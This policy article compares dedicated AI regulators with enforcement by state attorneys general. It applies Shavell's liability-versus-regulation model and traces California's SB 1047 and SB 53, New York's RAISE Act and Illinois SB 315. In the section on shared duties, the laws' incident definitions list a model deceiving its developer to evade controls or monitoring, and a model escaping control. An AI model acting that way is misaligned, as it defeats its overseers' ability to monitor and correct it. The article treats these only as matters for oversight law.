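# Dedicated AI regulators compared with enforcement by general prosecutors

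## What regulators and prosecutors can each do

Legislators who pass a law on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide who will enforce it. In the United States, the two main options are a dedicated regulator and a general prosecutor. A dedicated regulator is a public body whose main task is one industry or technology, with its own staff and legal powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. A general prosecutor is a public law officer who enforces many different laws, mainly by suing in court. In each state this is the attorney general, whom Horton (2026) describes as the state's chief legal officer and the representative of the public interest. Most of the attorneys general's work that matters here is civil, and they ask courts for money and orders, seldom for prison sentences. Legislators can also choose a middle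 option, an expert division inside a larger agency, which may advise, write rules or enforce.

The question is now pressing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. California has repeatedly considered a specialist AI body but has so far left enforcement of its frontier AI law to its Attorney General. Legislators elsewhere have also been cautious. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and foreign approaches by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the state bills that would have regulated most heavily had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

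### Five tasks

Enforcement involves writing rules, obtaining information, judging technical evidence, stopping dangers and punishing breaches. The table lists the usual tools for each task, but a regulator's powers depend on its founding statute, and attorneys general have different powers in different states.

| Task | Dedicated regulator | State attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Binding rules under a statute | Only where a statute grants the power; otherwise lawsuits and settlements |
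| Obtaining information | Inspections, regular reports, subpoenas | Subpoenas and other demands during an investigation |
| Judging technical evidence | Permanent technical staff | Lawyers and investigators, outside experts, then a court |
| Stopping a danger | Refusal or suspension of a licence, administrative orders | Injunctions from a court; cease-and-desist notices in some states |
| Punishing a breach | Fines, loss of a licence | Civil penalties and repayment to victims, through a court or a settlement |

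Rulemaking is an agency's power to issue binding rules under a statute, normally after public notice and comment. Suppose a statute requires developers to take "reasonable precautions" against the theft of a model. A regulator with rulemaking power could specify which security measures count as reasonable and tighten the list a year later without a new statute. An attorney general would normally have to argue before a judge about what "reasonable" meant in a particular case.

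A settlement can come close to a rule for one company. Stempson (2018) describes how 30 attorneys general settled with Toyota in 2013 over sudden, uncontrolled acceleration in its cars, in *Consumer Protection*, a chapter of a handbook from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The settlement, which bound only Toyota, required the company to stop reselling vehicles with safety defects, change how it monitored its "certified pre-owned" cars, compensate consumers and pay $29 million to the states.

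At least in California, specialist regulators and general prosecutors have similar powers to obtain information. Section 11180 of the California Government Code lets the head of each state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. Section 11181 lets them inspect and copy records, put written questions and issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for documents or testimony. The Attorney General has these powers as head of the state's Department of Justice. In a dispute over a subpoena to a company named Rocklite, the California Supreme Court held that courts can enforce such a demand even when no formal hearing is pending. Anyone who then defies the court's order faces punishment for contempt. The state's Corporations Commissioner, a specialist financial regulator, used the same sections to subpoena U.S. Financial Management, and the California Court of Appeal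 affirmed the judgment against the firm.

Other states give their attorneys general similar powers through the "civil investigative demand", a subpoena they can issue before filing a lawsuit. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law-school text, points out that most plaintiffs have no comparable power. But a regulator can also inspect on a schedule and collect reports from companies that nobody suspects of anything. An attorney general usually starts from a complaint, a news story or a leak, and has to know roughly what to ask for. Legislators can narrow this gap by requiring developers to send reports to the attorney general or to another office that shares them.

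Attorneys general look weakest on technical judgment. State consumer protection divisions had between two and 45 people when Stempson wrote, and those people covered everything from annuities to cars. The figure is several years old and leaves out the rest of each office, so it is a poor guide to what a large state could put into one important case. Still, a division of that size is unlikely to employ many machine-learning engineers. According to an article in Lawfare, state enforcers may be unable to tell a risky product from one that is merely new, and may over-regulate as a result. They can hire outside experts, and California's Government Code also allows state and federal agencies to assist the Attorney General with investigations related to the agencies' own jurisdictions. The value of that help in an AI case depends on how much expertise those agencies have already built.

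A specialist AI law does not itself provide the experts needed to enforce it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, lists limited institutional capacity among the main obstacles to monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and preventing the harm they cause.

A regulator with licensing powers can stop a danger by refusing or suspending permission to operate. One that can issue administrative orders can tell a company to halt, and the company can then challenge the order in court. An attorney general generally must first persuade a judge to grant an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute on business misconduct, is typical. Public prosecutors must bring cases under it exclusively in court, according to an opinion of the California Attorney General. Judges can grant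 temporary orders within days if the danger is plain. The danger from a frontier model may not be plain, and the attorney general has to explain it to a judge who has probably never evaluated such a model.

Regulators and prosecutors differ less in the punishments they can seek. NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101* lists civil penalties, restitution to consumers and, in some states, suspension of a licence or permit among the remedies open to attorneys general. Attorneys general can also settle before filing a complaint. A company that breaks such a settlement typically gives the state ready-made evidence of a violation, according to Stempson. A company that breaks a consent decree, which is a settlement under a court's authority, risks contempt.

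### The case for a specialist and the case for a generalist

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a dedicated AI agency with the protective mission of the FDA and the administrative design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending. It argues that AI resembles drugs and financial products in two ways. The technology is opaque, so judging it takes expertise that ordinary courts lack, and the possible harm is severe or widespread, so someone needs authority to act in advance. The paper adds that lawsuits over chatbots and suicide take years, which is a fair complaint about courts but doesn't establish that an agency would be quick.

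*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects several related arguments by legal scholars for before-harm enforcement, meaning action against a breach or danger before anyone has been hurt. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that the complexity of AI makes litigation expensive and puts justice out of reach for ordinary people. Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski argue that regulation in advance can shape how companies design their systems, whereas damages can only compensate the injured. Expense is less of an obstacle for an attorney general, who has public money and investigative powers that a private victim lacks, but the argument about design applies to any enforcer who must wait for an injury.

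Until recently, regulators could roughly identify the most capable models by the computing power used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that if progress came from elsewhere, more companies might compete at the frontier, with methods that are harder to predict. It proposes building up regulatory capacity as one response. A regulator that can revise its own rules would have an advantage in that situation, provided it notices the change.

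The usual worry about a dedicated regulator is regulatory capture, in which it drifts toward serving the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery. A regulator that deals with the same few companies every week depends on them for information, recruits from them and may lose staff to them, and in time its officials can come to see problems as the companies do. Capture is harder to avoid in AI because there are few experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty in its own proposal, under which licensed private bodies would oversee developers. Some of the bodies' experts would probably come from the industry and might still have a financial stake in it. The paper suggests making them sell those stakes, barring recent industry employees from boards and capping the share of staff with an industry background.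 A public regulator would hire from the same pool and could use the same safeguards, though these would exclude some of the people who understand the technology best.

An attorney general is less exposed to capture by AI companies because those companies are a small part of the office's work. The office already has lawyers, investigators and a budget, so legislators don't need to create a new agency. Its wide jurisdiction lets it use general consumer law against an AI company that misleads customers, without waiting for a statute on AI. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) warns developers of that risk. Attorneys general from many states can also pool their resources against one company. They mostly have to prove their cases in court, so the company can challenge the evidence before an independent judge. Some people regard liability after the fact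 as both less burdensome and more effective than any regulator, a view that *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports without adopting.

But because general prosecutors have a broad remit, AI cases compete with others for their attention. According to Stempson, a consumer protection division with limited resources chooses cases partly by the number of consumers affected, the effect on them and the publicity value of the case. A missing safeguard at an AI laboratory, with no victims yet, would rank low by these criteria. Priorities also depend on who holds the office. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm that tracks attorneys general, expects that year's attorney general elections to define enforcement going into 2027. An attorney general who is independent of the AI industry may therefore still have little interest in it.

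### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory behind this debate decades before frontier AI. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compared two ways of making people careful. Under liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause. Under safety regulation, the state requires precautions in advance. Four factors determine which works better:

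- Knowledge of the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people running the activity, which is an advantage if they understand its dangers better than officials do. Regulation gains if the officials know more.
- Ability to pay. A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell and other economists call this the judgment-proof problem.
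- The chance of escaping suit. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, may discover it years later, or may each lose too little to bother suing.
- Administrative cost. The state bears the cost of regulation whether or not an accident happens, while courts become involved only after one.

A companion paper puts the second and third factors into a formula. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes p for the probability of an accident, h for the harm it would do, q for the probability that the injurer then faces a suit, and y for the injurer's assets. Society's expected loss is p × h. The injurer's expected liability is

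p × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a suit is certain and the injurer can pay in full, the two amounts are equal and the injurer has the right incentive. Otherwise the injurer bears only part of the cost and takes too little care.

Suppose an AI developer can spend $150 million on a precaution that cuts the probability of a $50 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. This reduces the expected harm to society from $500 million to $250 million, so the developer ought to buy the precaution. But if the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability would fall by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million. A developer that considers only its own costs would therefore skip the precaution. A 50% chance of escaping suit would halve its saving to $50 million.

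| Reduction in the developer's expected liability | Suit certain | 50% chance of escaping suit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay the full $50 billion | $250 million | $125 million |
| Developer can pay $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

The saving exceeds the precaution's $150 million cost only in the top left case. Even a developer that could pay for the whole disaster skips the precaution if it has a 50% chance of not being sued.

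Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), explains that courts can raise damages to make up for the cases that escape. If injurers face suit half the time, double damages restore the incentive. This works only if injurers can pay the higher damages. In the example, the award would be $100 billion, which a developer with $50 billion can't pay, so its saving stays at $125 million.

Regulation avoids both problems, since a requirement to take the precaution applies regardless of what the developer could later pay. Its weakness in Shavell's model is that the regulator doesn't know how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average. Low-risk parties then spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability works better than the uniform standard if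 injurers have $70,000 in assets and face a 65% chance of suit, but the standard works better if they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

Shavell mainly recommends using both regulation and liability in most cases. Liability leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than regulation requires, so the regulator can set a lower minimum than it otherwise would. If the threat of suit is weak enough, however, regulation has to control the risk alone.

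Frontier AI seems to resemble the hazards for which Shavell favours regulation, such as nuclear accidents and toxic chemicals, because its worst harms could exceed a company's assets and may be hard to trace. It is less clear whether knowledge of the risks also favours regulation. Developers know their own models better than any official does, which favours liability. But Shavell also extends his analysis to risks that only the regulator understands, where regulation does better if the danger is much greater than companies believe. A regulator might be in that position if it saw test results from every developer, but not if it relied on what each company chose to disclose.

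Shavell's model also overstates how well a regulator would perform. Its regulator doesn't know each party's circumstances, but it knows how well precautions work and chooses the best standard. A real regulator might require the $150 million precaution because it wrongly believes that the precaution halves the risk. If the precaution reduced the probability only from 1% to 0.8%, the expected benefit would be $100 million and the rule would waste $50 million. Courts make mistakes too, and Shavell notes in his survey that fear of being wrongly found negligent can lead companies to take excessive care. The model leaves out regulatory capture, although Shavell concedes that interest groups influence the choices societies actually make. It also omits administrative costs. Liability's advantage there is smaller than it first appears, because several estimates in the survey put the liability system's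 costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

A bigger difficulty in applying this to the choice of an enforcer is that Shavell compares regulation with lawsuits for harm, and an attorney general doesn't fit wholly into either category. An attorney general can sue over losses too scattered for any one victim to pursue, which makes a suit more likely, but can't make a bankrupt company pay. If legislators impose a duty in advance, an attorney general can also sue over a breach before any accident happens.

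In the invented example, the developer with $20 billion that is certain to be sued still gains $50 million by skipping the precaution. A penalty of more than $50 million for skipping it would change the decision if the penalty were certain. If the enforcer finds only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Either a regulator or a prosecutor could collect it, so the theory supports duties that apply before harm more strongly than it supports a new agency to enforce them. The argument for an agency depends on whether its staff would find more breaches than prosecutors would.

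## The Frontier Model Division in California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. He wanted developers of the largest AI models to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

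The first version of Wiener's bill proposed a specialist body called the Frontier Model Division. By July the Division answered to a Board of Frontier Models, and in August Wiener removed the Division and kept the Board. In every version, suing companies was the Attorney General's job, and neither body could sue or fine them. The Division is therefore an example of the middle option, an expert division that supports a general prosecutor.

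The bill applied to "covered models". In the February version of the bill, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or models of similar ability. By June, a model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, unless a developer had made it by further training an existing covered model.

| | February | July | August, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist body | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division, in the Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models | Board of Frontier Models, in the Government Operations Agency |
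| Staff or members | No staff number set | Five board members; no staff number set | Nine board members; the agency's staff write the rules |
| Funding | Fees on developers, which the Legislature must release | Same as February | No fees or dedicated fund |
| Power over thresholds | None | Division revises the computing thresholds yearly, starting by January 2027 | Agency revises them on the same schedule, with the Board's approval |
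| Safety guidance | Division writes it; developers must implement it | Division writes it; developers must consider it | Agency writes it, with the Board's approval; developers must consider it |
| Audits | Division accredits outside certifiers | Yearly audits from 2028; Division suggests good practice | Yearly audits from 2026; agency writes binding rules, with the Board's approval |
| Who receives developers' reports | Division | Division | Attorney General |
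| Relation to the Attorney General | Division advises on possible violations | Same as February | No duty to advise |

### The February bill

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) put the Division in a department that mainly oversees the state's own information technology projects. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to make one of the critical harms significantly easier to cause. If it could rule this out, the developer had to send the Division a certification under penalty of perjury, with its reasons. If not, the developer had to adopt a list of safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down, and certify its compliance every year. Developers also had 72 hours to report safety incidents,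 such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves).

The Division would review the yearly certifications, publish a summary of its findings, release anonymised incident reports and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model, and describe the AI events that might justify a state of emergency and the orders a governor could then give. The idea of an emergency shutdown came back in California in 2026.

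Prosecutors are weakest at obtaining regular information and judging technical evidence, and the Division would have helped with both. It would also have had something close to rulemaking power. The bill would have required developers without a safety determination to implement all of what it called the Division's "guidance", and their safety plans would have had to meet any further criteria the Division set. Any risk the Division identified would have counted legally as reasonably foreseeable, and a developer that ignored it couldn't have relied on its own finding that a model was safe.

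If the Division thought a certification was wrong, it could only take its concerns to the Attorney General. The bill let it request records from the operators of large computing clusters, but gave it no power to inspect a developer, issue a subpoena or halt a training run.

The February text stated that the Attorney General "shall commence a civil action" on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. This duty would have addressed one of the main worries about general prosecutors, that they would give low priority to a missing safeguard with no victims. Later versions of the bill dropped it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the bill as authorising the Attorney General to sue, and the July text said "may". From then on, the Attorney General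 could have declined to sue even if the Division had reported a clear violation.

### A board above the Division

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took it up and proposed the five-member board, yearly revision of the computing thresholds and mandatory outside audits. The committee explained its reasoning in an analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

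The committee mostly defended the bill against the charge of overreach. It noted that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million in computing power, a threshold only the Legislature could change. It also noted that the risk assessments resembled national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and that the bill created no licensing regime, so developers wouldn't need the state's permission to train or release a model. The committee called the result a strong framework for oversight but added that "the devil will be in the details". Wiener had promised to keep working on several of those details, including the Board's structure and responsibilities.

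The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) moved the Division from the Department of Technology to its parent, the Government Operations Agency. The Governor would choose three of the five board members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one. The Governor could also appoint and dismiss the Board's executive officer.

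This arrangement gave the AI industry a seat on the Board that supervised the industry's regulator. The July text had no conflict-of-interest rule for board members, so only other state law could have barred a member with a stake in a regulated company. The final bill kept the industry seat but barred members from having a financial interest in any entity that the Board regulated and from taking instructions from anyone else.

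The July version gave the Division its first formal rulemaking power. By January 2027, and every year afterwards, it had to issue regulations updating the computing thresholds, after considering scientific developments, similar federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. If it missed the deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force. Even if the Division had lowered the main threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, a newly trained model that cost $60 million would still have been exempt because of the $100 million cost floor.

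The February bill told developers to implement guidance from the Division and other standard-setters, but a later version only required them to "consider" it. A developer could presumably read the guidance, explain why it disagreed and do something else, though a court might later ask whether the developer's approach was reasonable.

No version of the bill set a budget or a staff number for the Division. The privacy committee's analysis records the fiscal effect only as "keyed fiscal", a label for bills that must go through a fiscal committee. SB 69, a bill in the following session, offers a rough comparison because it would have built AI expertise inside the Attorney General's department. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the department expected to spend $3.8 million in the first year. After that, it expected to spend $7 million a year on 28 staff positions and outside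 consultants.

The Division's duties were different, so its cost might have been too, but fees could easily have covered a budget of $7 million. If ten developers had shared that amount equally, each would have paid $700,000 a year, less than 1% of the minimum computing cost of a newly trained covered model. However, the Division could have spent its fees only after the Legislature appropriated them, so a later Legislature that opposed the Division could have cut off its funding without repealing the law.

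### Who wanted the Division gone

Industry groups objected to the bill as a whole before the Board existed. In a coalition letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee in May, SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, said the federal government was already dealing with the issue appropriately. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the United States' position as a technology leader.

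Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes, one of which was to "eliminate the Frontier Model Division". It made the offer in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024).

Anthropic first objected that the July text let the state seek large penalties from a developer whose safety plan fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. It thought this approach might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that AI safety was still a matter of original research. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It saw a substantial risk that state agencies would "simply be wrong" about which precautions worked, and that their mistakes would burden companies without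 making anyone safer.

It therefore objected that the Division had a broad but vague mandate to set standards in a fast-moving field and no experience of building frontier models. It also warned that the Division would have wide latitude, and that the Division's opinions or political agenda might lead it to harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies.

Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety plan and decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, if it made false statements about one, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability. No one would need to set standards in advance, so the Division would have nothing to do. The Government Operations Agency's only remaining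 power would be to raise the computing threshold after public notice and comment, which could only reduce the number of models covered.

Anthropic was asking for lighter regulation of itself, but it had also tested a safety policy of the kind the bill required and knew how hard that was. Its argument rests essentially on Shavell's first factor, knowledge of the risk. The argument is weaker on his second, ability to pay, because the bill addressed disasters that could bankrupt a developer. Anthropic itself wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

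A new Division would have known less than Anthropic about training models, but it would have learned things that no single developer knew from the certifications and incident reports of every covered developer. With the Division removed, no public body would build up this knowledge as its main job.

Wiener accepted part of the request on 15 August, when he agreed to amendments that removed the Division and sent developers' compliance statements and incident reports straight to the Attorney General. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the change to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead". He added that the Government Operations Agency, overseen by the Board, would take over the Division's three most important jobs: revising the thresholds, issuing safety guidance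 and regulating auditors. Wiener maintained that the Attorney General had always been the bill's enforcer, so losing the Division wouldn't significantly weaken the state's power over bad actors.

He was right about formal powers, since the Division could never have taken a company to court. But the Attorney General would have received the same technical reports without the specialists who were supposed to read them. The final bill, which the California Legislature passed, reserved seats on the nine-member Board for specialists in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and two for academics with expertise in AI. However, the Board's stated job was to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. It didn't include reviewing developers' reports or advising the Attorney General.

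Private auditors took over much of the technical checking. The July version required yearly audits from 2028, with voluntary guidance on how to conduct them. In August Wiener moved the start to January 2026 and told the agency to write binding rules for auditors by January 2027. Auditors would see developers' full safety plans, and the Attorney General could demand the auditors' unredacted reports. The August version was stricter in some ways, but it made the Attorney General dependent on auditors whom the developers hired. The first audits might also have taken place up to a year before the agency wrote the rules for them.

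After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a second letter, dated 21 August, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. It still worried about the combination of audits and agency guidance. The agency's guidance to developers wasn't binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors had to judge whether a developer had used "reasonable care". Anthropic thought that if the agency handled this badly, the audits could bring back the rigid standards that Wiener had taken out of the bill.

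Other opponents didn't change their minds. In a 19 August letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Acting before harm

The August amendments also changed what the Attorney General could do before anyone was hurt. They narrowed the availability of financial penalties but broadened the bill's text on injunctions, though supporters and critics alike described the change as a narrowing.

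| Remedy against a developer | July | August, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | For any violation from 2026 | Only if the violation causes harm or is an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only if the model has caused harm or is an imminent threat to public safety | No such condition in the bill; the ordinary rules for injunctions apply |

For a first violation, the main penalty in both versions could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it could reach 30%. Suppose a developer trained a model using $100 million of computing power without writing a safety plan. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million immediately. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the developer to write the plan, but could have collected the penalty only if the violation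 caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

This went further than Anthropic had asked. The changes proposed in its July letter would have let the state enforce the duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan before any harm occurred. Calvin said Wiener had limited penalties to ease concerns about premature enforcement. Some smaller penalties remained available before harm occurred, including for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings and companies that retaliated against whistleblowers.

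The earlier penalties were probably too low to change some developers' decisions anyway. In the previous section's invented example, the developer gains $50 million by skipping a precaution. Even if a penalty were certain, a first penalty of 10% of the model's computing costs would cancel that gain only if those costs were at least $500 million. A developer with a cheaper model could have paid the penalty and still profited, at least the first time. After August, it could have skipped the precaution without facing the main penalty until the danger was imminent.

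Calvin argued that the change to injunctions only brought the bill into line with existing California law. Courts there grant an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". Anthropic was more concerned that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. It called this "a vector for overreach", though it considered pre-harm enforcement much narrower overall than before.

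The usefulness of the injunction power would have depended on the evidence available. To stop a release, the Attorney General would have had to convince a judge that a model that had not yet harmed anyone threatened irreparable injury. An auditor's report or a whistleblower's complaint might have helped. The amendments that allowed such a request also removed the government experts whose advice would have been most useful in making it.

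### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when introducing the bill, and didn't object to it or to the Attorney General's role, the audits or the agency's rules. The Frontier Model Division had been removed from the bill six weeks earlier, so the veto wasn't a decision about the Division.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill didn't consider whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

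Newsom also wanted the state's approach to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, which he thought the bill lacked. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He supported safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, though he didn't say who should enforce them. This put him closer to supporting enforcement before harm occurs than Anthropic had been in July.

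Only one of Newsom's objections, adaptability, touched on institutions. He called it "critical" for a technology still in its infancy and wrote that any effective framework had to keep pace with AI. He didn't discuss the bill's own way of doing this, which was to have the Government Operations Agency revise the computing thresholds and safety guidance every year. Those revisions wouldn't have met his main objection anyway, because the agency couldn't change the $100 million floor and so couldn't have covered a dangerous new model that cost less than that to train.

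Legislators can make a law adaptable in at least two ways, and each suits a different enforcer. They can give an agency broad power to rewrite the rules, including which models the rules cover. Or they can write fewer rules and let companies adjust their own precautions, which Anthropic preferred. In its August 2024 letter, the company recommended outside auditors, incentives, and requirements to have a safety process, without specifying what the process should contain. It added that more prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

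Newsom's preferred test seems to favour a dedicated regulator. He asked whether regulation should depend on a system's actual risks, whatever it had cost to build. Anyone with a developer's accounts can apply a cost threshold, but judging actual risk means testing models and interpreting the results. A state that wanted to do this across many kinds of model would need more technical staff than SB 1047 provided. Newsom noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national security risks and that California agencies were studying AI threats to critical infrastructure. He didn't explain how their findings would become enforceable duties for developers.

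The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in a press release the same day, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Newsom also announced that day that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He later convened a working group on frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, Wiener's 2025 successor bill.

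## Three state laws on frontier AI and who enforces them

Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 made California the first state to regulate developers of frontier models directly, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026.

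The three laws give developers almost the same duties, and in each state the attorney general sues for the main penalties. The laws differ in who reads developers' reports and who checks their claims. California relies on its emergency services office, and New York relies on a new office inside its financial regulator. In Illinois, reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the law adds private auditors to check developers' claims. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027, so a comparison must rely mostly on the laws' texts.

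### The shared duties

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also publish a report with every new model and, usually every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

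Under these laws, a company writes its own framework and breaks the law if it ignores or misdescribes what it wrote. None of them sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Anthropic asked for something close to this in July 2024 and supported SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by another law firm, calls the frameworks required in California and New York identical, but the wording differs slightly. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company might find it harder to satisfy New York's law with a vague document.

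All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

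Only deception can count as an incident before any harm occurs. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will, in one incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

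| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
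| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| General power to write rules under the Act | None | The new office | None |
| Fees on large developers | None | Equal to the cost of running the Act | Equal to the cost of running the Act |
| Compulsory independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty the attorney general can seek | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

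### What California cut from SB 53

In July 2025, SB 53 still gave most of the state's work to the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version of the bill that would have required developers to send incident reports directly to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could also have updated the definition of a "large developer" through regulations, by January 2027 and every year afterwards, which would have given a general prosecutor one of the main powers of a regulator.

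The power was narrow. The Attorney General would have had to consider federal and international thresholds, hear from academics, companies and the open-source community, and aim for definitions that outsiders could verify. If a smaller company, or one well behind the frontier, posed a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only have proposed a response to the Legislature.

Before the final vote, legislators removed the power to change the definitions. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions instead, and from January 2027 it must report to the Legislature every year on whether to change them. The Department can only recommend changes, so Latham & Watkins overstates its role by calling this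 "a built-in mechanism to revise the key definitions". If a company built a dangerous model with half the computing power the definition requires, it would have no duties under SB 53 for that model until legislators passed another bill and the governor signed it.

The committee had also wanted yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits, and California still had no mandatory independent AI audit in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

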